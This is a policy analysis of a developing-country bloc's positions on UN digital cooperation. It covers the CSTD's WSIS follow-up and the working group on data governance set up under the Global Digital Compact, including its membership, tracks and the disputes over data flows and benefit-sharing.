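The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development reaffirmed its role in reviewing WSIS and following up the Compact. It did not claim the power to make decisions on digital cooperation. On enhanced cooperation, it repeated two sentences from the zero draft almost word for word and included none of the Group's additions. One says internet governance should keep following the Geneva and Tunis outcomes. The other notes that the second working group was supposed to develop recommendations, but does not mention that the working group failed to agree on any.

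On finance, the Commission kept its reference to the special funding needs of developing countries but dropped the 2025 reference to donors' aid commitments. However, it asked the new task force for concrete recommendations in 2027 "for consideration by Member States" and invited it to monitor financial commitments. The Group had asked for the same kind of recommendations in December.

The Commission also kept a paragraph urging states not to apply unilateral economic measures that violate international law, and added a reference to developing countries.

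The joint roadmap had its own consultation on 21 April. UNGIS had already produced a table matching the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS activities, and the roadmap was meant to turn this into a plan. UNCTAD, the chair of UNGIS, and ITU, its secretariat, presented the first version. Participants welcomed it but wanted more detail. In its resolution, the Commission asked for an updated version every year, with timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets. The Group had asked for measurable goals the previous July, though other governments could have wanted them too.

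The Commission's official report lists no government speakers in the roadmap consultation. In the wider WSIS discussion that day, Algeria, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Mozambique and Tanzania spoke on their own behalf. Only Italy spoke for a bloc, the European Union.

The report lists no Group statement in the discussions on AI, data governance or technical cooperation either. The Group may still have coordinated its members in the informal talks on the resolution.

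The Commission will take up much of the remaining work again between 19 and 23 April 2027. By then, UNGIS is due to update the roadmap, the task force to make its recommendations on finance, and the agencies to report on plans for each action line.

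## Where does the Group stand on the working group on data governance?

The Group has no known joint position on the working group on data governance, which UN member states requested in the Global Digital Compact. In the talks on the Compact, the Group asked for international rules on data and a fairer share of the benefits, but it got a working group that can make recommendations. The April 2027 session will also take up the working group's report.

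Sixteen Group members and China hold 17 of the working group's 27 state seats, but as far as is known, they have contributed only as individual countries. The working group originally planned to report in April 2026 but was still preparing its report in November.

### The Group's demands in the Compact talks

Cuba spoke for the Group at a consultation on data protection in New York on 24 April 2023. It said that protection was "only one aspect of data governance" and spent most of the statement on who profits from data. Trip records from a taxi app, for example, are worth little until a company stores, combines and analyses them. A few global platforms do most of this profitable work, and the Group feared that developing countries would become "mere raw data providers".

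The Group wanted the infrastructure and skills to do more of the work at home. It also wanted technology transfer, and tax and competition policies to deal with the platforms' market power. It complained that some countries' regulations spill over into other countries, and said that data rules "cannot be unilaterally defined" and that the UN should have a key role.

Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77, was more specific on 29 February 2024, when governments were discussing an outline of the Compact. It called for "international rules on inclusive data governance and data protection" and for cooperation that would let data cross borders to "maximize development gains". It also wanted to avoid monopolies.

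So the Group was not against cross-border data flows. Neither statement mentions data sovereignty or data localisation (requiring companies to keep data inside a country), but the Group asked for respect for "digital sovereignty" a year later, in the WSIS+20 review.

### What paragraph 48 asked for

In paragraph 48 of the Compact, governments asked the Commission to set up a working group for a "multi-stakeholder dialogue" on data governance. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists four things that its recommendations may include:

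- fundamental principles of data governance
- proposals to support interoperability between data systems
- "considerations of sharing the benefits of data"
- options for safe, secure and trusted data flows, including across borders

The third item, on benefits, is the closest to what the Group had asked for, and also the vaguest. The working group may offer "proposals" on interoperability and "options" on data flows, but only "considerations" on benefits.

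The working group must report to the General Assembly no later than the Assembly's 81st session, which runs from September 2026 to September 2027. Under paragraph 49, governments will then build on the results as they "pursue common understandings", according to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*. This falls far short of the international rules that the Group wanted.

### Who sits on the working group

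On 17 March 2025, the Commission's Bureau, made up of its chair and vice-chairs, decided that the working group would have 27 state and 27 non-state members.

All seven African states on the working group belong to the Group: Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Djibouti, Egypt, the Gambia, Rwanda and Tanzania. So do India, Indonesia, Oman and the Philippines from Asia, and Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador and Peru from Latin America. With China, the total is 17. The other ten states are the United States, Canada, Japan and seven European countries.

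The Group and China therefore have almost two-thirds of the state seats but less than a third of all seats. The non-state half consists of eight members each from business and civil society, seven academics and four people from technical bodies. Six of the seven academics work at American or European institutions, and the seventh is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The civil society members are more mixed and come from organisations such as IT for Change in India and the African Digital Rights Network. Other states can attend and contribute as observers.

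The first chair, Peter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and the Bureau agreed to nominate Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as interim chair. By April 2026 UNCTAD was listing him simply as chair. Brazil belongs to the Group, so a diplomat from a member country has overseen the drafting of the report, though in a neutral role.

### The argument over the terms of reference

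An early draft, *Suggested Terms of Reference for the UN CSTD Multi-Stakeholder Working Group*, was quite close to the Group's views. It provided for "fair sharing of the benefits of data, particularly for developing countries" and for data flows that "uphold sovereignty, privacy, and security". This was probably the Bureau's draft, which members set aside at their first meeting in May 2025 to start again.

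The United States opposed any reference to the 2030 Agenda. Brazil, Ecuador and Indonesia wanted to keep the Compact's language on sustainable development and equity, as did Canada, Switzerland and Austria. The dispute was mainly between the United States and everyone else who spoke on the point, rather than between rich and poor countries.

The United States also argued that data governance was a national matter, "consistent with state sovereignty", and that the working group should stick to sharing information and building capacity. Many developing countries also appeal to sovereignty, but they do so to stop foreign companies and trade agreements from limiting their choices. If the American view prevailed, there would be no common principles, let alone the international rules that the Group called for in 2024.

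Members settled the matter in July with a very short text. It defines the mandate as the one "articulated in Paragraph 48", so members did not have to agree on which parts of the Compact to repeat.

The working group also agreed on how to report disagreements. The United States had wanted every published text, even a summary of dissenting views, to require consensus, which would have let any member block it. Under the final rules, the chair can describe unresolved disagreements in a note but can't present one side as the majority. The Group's members therefore cannot outvote anybody, and the note would not show it if all 17 took the same side. Still, no single country can keep their views out of the report. The rule also makes the working group less likely to fail completely than the Commission's working groups on enhanced cooperation, which ended without recommendations.

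### The four tracks

The working group divided its work into four tracks that match the list in paragraph 48. One government and one non-state member lead each track, and all four governments belong to the Group.

| Track | Leads | Submissions by September 2025 | What the track is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Tanzania; Alejandro Saucedo of Zalando, an online retailer | 28 | Shared principles, and conflicts between them, such as openness against privacy |
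| Interoperability | Indonesia; Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation | 31 | How different data systems and laws can work together |
| Sharing benefits | Brazil; Nick Ashton-Hart of APCO Worldwide, a consultancy | 23 | Who gains from data, financially and otherwise |
| Data flows | Ecuador; Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton | 25 | The terms on which data crosses borders |

Interoperability has a technical side and a legal side. Two hospitals can exchange patient records if their software uses the same format, but if they are in different countries, each country must also accept the other's privacy law. Some civil society groups support common formats but worry that common laws would be those of the richest economies.

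The tracks overlap a good deal. Sovereignty, for instance, comes up in all of them. At an online discussion in September 2025, Ávila warned that following so many separate consultations could disadvantage developing countries and non-state groups, according to Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025).

**An example of benefit-sharing.** ETC Group, a civil society organisation, described one possible model in its submission on benefits, which Gurumurthy (2026), in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, summarised. It starts with genetic data:

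1. Scientists record the genetic sequence of a plant and put it in a database.
2. A company uses the sequence to train an AI model. It never needs a sample of the plant, so the country or community that the plant came from has nothing to bargain with.
3. The company pays into an international fund, which shares out the money.

ETC Group says governments have already accepted in principle that those who use genetic sequences in AI should pay into such a fund. It wants to extend the obligation to ecological data and data from communities, so a company that trained a model on farmers' soil records would also have to pay. A fund avoids the impractical task of pricing every record, but governments would still have to decide who pays, how much, and what happens if a company refuses.

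### Data sovereignty or open flows?

Canada and several business members support "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as there are safeguards for privacy and security. Canada seeks trade agreements that prohibit data localisation, with exceptions for security and other legitimate public policies.

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) argues that countries can have both open data flows and control over their data if they keep their own laws and recognise each other's as good enough. It says that conflicting national rules are hardest on small firms, which can't afford to comply with all of them. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society, a technical body, adds that forced data localisation goes against the basic design of the internet and makes it less secure.

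The WTO cited a study which found that global exports would grow by 3.6% and global GDP by 1.77% if every economy adopted open data rules with safeguards.

Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, also a member of the working group, replies that such totals do not show who gets the money. Gurumurthy argues that most existing rules on data flows have helped dominant companies expand, and that countries without strong digital industries will remain suppliers of raw data. The Group made essentially the same complaint in 2023, and the WTO's figures do not address it. Canada itself concedes that large companies may benefit first from more compatible rules.

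Gurumurthy also thinks individual consent is too narrow a basis for governing data. One farmer can agree to share crop records, but thousands of such records reveal things about a whole region, including people who were never asked. IT for Change therefore wants collective rights over data, and wants to keep data flows out of trade agreements. In another submission, the campaign group Rethink Trade gives a legal reason for keeping them out. It says the exceptions in such agreements follow older WTO rules and do not guarantee a country's right to regulate.

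The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, makes a similar case in its contribution to the Commission's next session. It says states need the freedom to require localisation, whether for privacy, security or the local economy, and points out that two countries have 90% of the world's AI computing capacity (South Centre, 2026).

That figure also weakens the case for localisation, because a country can keep its data at home and still lack the machines to process it. The South Centre partly accepts this, saying that even well-designed rules remain "aspirational rather than effective" without money and capable institutions.

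Its example of benefit-sharing is a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and a group of American authors. The South Centre says that rightsholders in developing countries can't easily get similar remedies. This is a fair point about access to courts. But copyright protects books, not facts, and much of the data developing countries worry about is facts about health, farming or transport. A fund like the one ETC Group describes would fit that kind of data better.

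The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Gurumurthy accepts cross-border flows if they have a defined purpose and conditions, and the ICC accepts that national laws will differ. They disagree mostly about whether a country should be able to hold data back for economic reasons, and whether companies should pay for data they can now collect for free.

### Should companies and civil society have half the seats?

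The argument for equal seats is mainly about expertise, because companies and technical bodies run the systems that any recommendations would affect. Muhammadou Kah, the Gambia's ambassador and the vice-chair who represents the state members, praised the balanced composition for its inclusivity and "diversity of expertise" (Kah (2025), in *Progress Report by the Vice-Chair of the Working Group on Data Governance*).

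The Group usually prefers governments to be in charge. In its February 2024 statement, it asked how far non-state stakeholders would take part in the Compact negotiations, which it called an "intergovernmental process". It is not known to have objected to the working group's equal split. One reason may be that the working group only gives advice, and governments decide what to do with it.

Not all the non-state seats help business either. Companies and their associations hold eight of the 27, the same number as civil society, and Gurumurthy, one of the strongest advocates of data sovereignty, has a non-state seat. Ávila's worry about the workload is probably more serious for developing countries. A large company can pay somebody to follow all four tracks, while a small diplomatic mission in Geneva may struggle to follow one.

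### From the zero draft to the General Assembly

| Meeting | Scheduled dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–2 May 2025 | Terms of reference |
| Second | 3–4 July 2025 | Terms of reference and work plan |
| Third | 15–16 September 2025 | Submissions on the four tracks |
| Fourth | 18–19 November 2025 | Structure of the report |
| Fifth | 2–3 March 2026 | Outline of the report |
| Sixth | 18–19 June 2026 | Zero draft |
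| Seventh | 8–9 September 2026 | Preparing the report |
| Eighth | 4–5 November 2026 | Preparing the report |

In November 2025, Kah said that 64 members and observers had sent submissions and that the working group would report to the Commission the following April. The schedule slipped. Members were still discussing an outline in March, and the zero draft did not come before them until June, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026).

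The report had not reached the General Assembly by early December 2026. In July the CSTD (2026) told ECOSOC that it would consider the report in April 2027 and then send it to the Assembly's 81st session. This would still meet the deadline in the Compact but would leave governments only about five months to discuss the report before the session ends.

The working group has no known final recommendations. One passage of its zero draft is public through an undated brief by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, whose representative Claire Melamed is the group's other vice-chair. The passage calls for "coordinated governance approaches" to data and AI, because AI systems depend on good, traceable data. The brief suggests going further, for example by treating data labelers' pay and working conditions as part of benefit-sharing.

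UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) describes the November meeting as one in a series held to prepare the report and mentions no later draft. The disputes over localisation, trade rules and payment for data are the most likely subjects for a chair's note if members can't settle them.

### Where the Group's members differ

If the Group has taken a joint position, it is most likely in the declaration that its foreign ministers adopt in New York each September or in a statement at the Commission's inter-sessional panel of 6 November 2026. It is unclear whether the 2026 declaration or any statement at the panel contains one.

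The panel prepared for the Commission's 2027 theme, "Data Governance for Development: From Asymmetry to Equitable Stewardship". In May 2025, the Gambia and civil society members had asked for the terms of reference to cover data stewardship and imbalances of power. The theme's title is close to that request but does not mention sovereignty.

The secretariat sent a questionnaire on the theme. Ten of the replies in UNCTAD's *Non-Official Documents* come from individual states, five of which are Group members: Brazil, Burkina Faso, Iran, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. China (2026) also replied in its own name. The questionnaire covers each country's own experience, so the lack of a Group reply in these documents is not very surprising.

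Brazil has probably put the most work into the working group. It supplies the chair and co-leads the track on benefits. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Road to WSIS+20* says that Brazil chose not to emphasise data governance in the WSIS+20 review because the working group was already dealing with it. The Group, however, did raise data governance in the review.

China has a seat on the working group but is also home to a separate forum, the World Data Organization, which was founded in Beijing in March 2026. It has more than 200 members from over 40 countries, including companies, universities and think tanks. According to the South Centre, one of its aims is to help multinational companies spend less on complying with different countries' data rules. That aim is closer to the ICC's complaint about conflicting laws than to the South Centre's own defence of localisation. The organisation is also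 outside the UN, although the Group said in 2023 that it wanted the main work on data to happen within the UN. China may see the two forums as complementary.

**India's** position is less clear. The South Centre praises AgriStack, a government system that links registers of farmers, village maps and crops and relies on farmers' consent. AgriStack is an example of how India manages farm data at home, but it gives little indication of what rules India wants for data that leaves the country.

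Other members are further apart. Gurumurthy reports that Iran, an observer, wants respect for states' sovereignty over data and says that whole societies have rights over the data they produce. Colombia is more interested in making data transfers work. It sees a role for intermediaries that check whether a transfer complies with privacy law, and it wants rules that give companies certainty. Indonesia stresses the high cost of compliance and developing countries' lack of influence over international rules.
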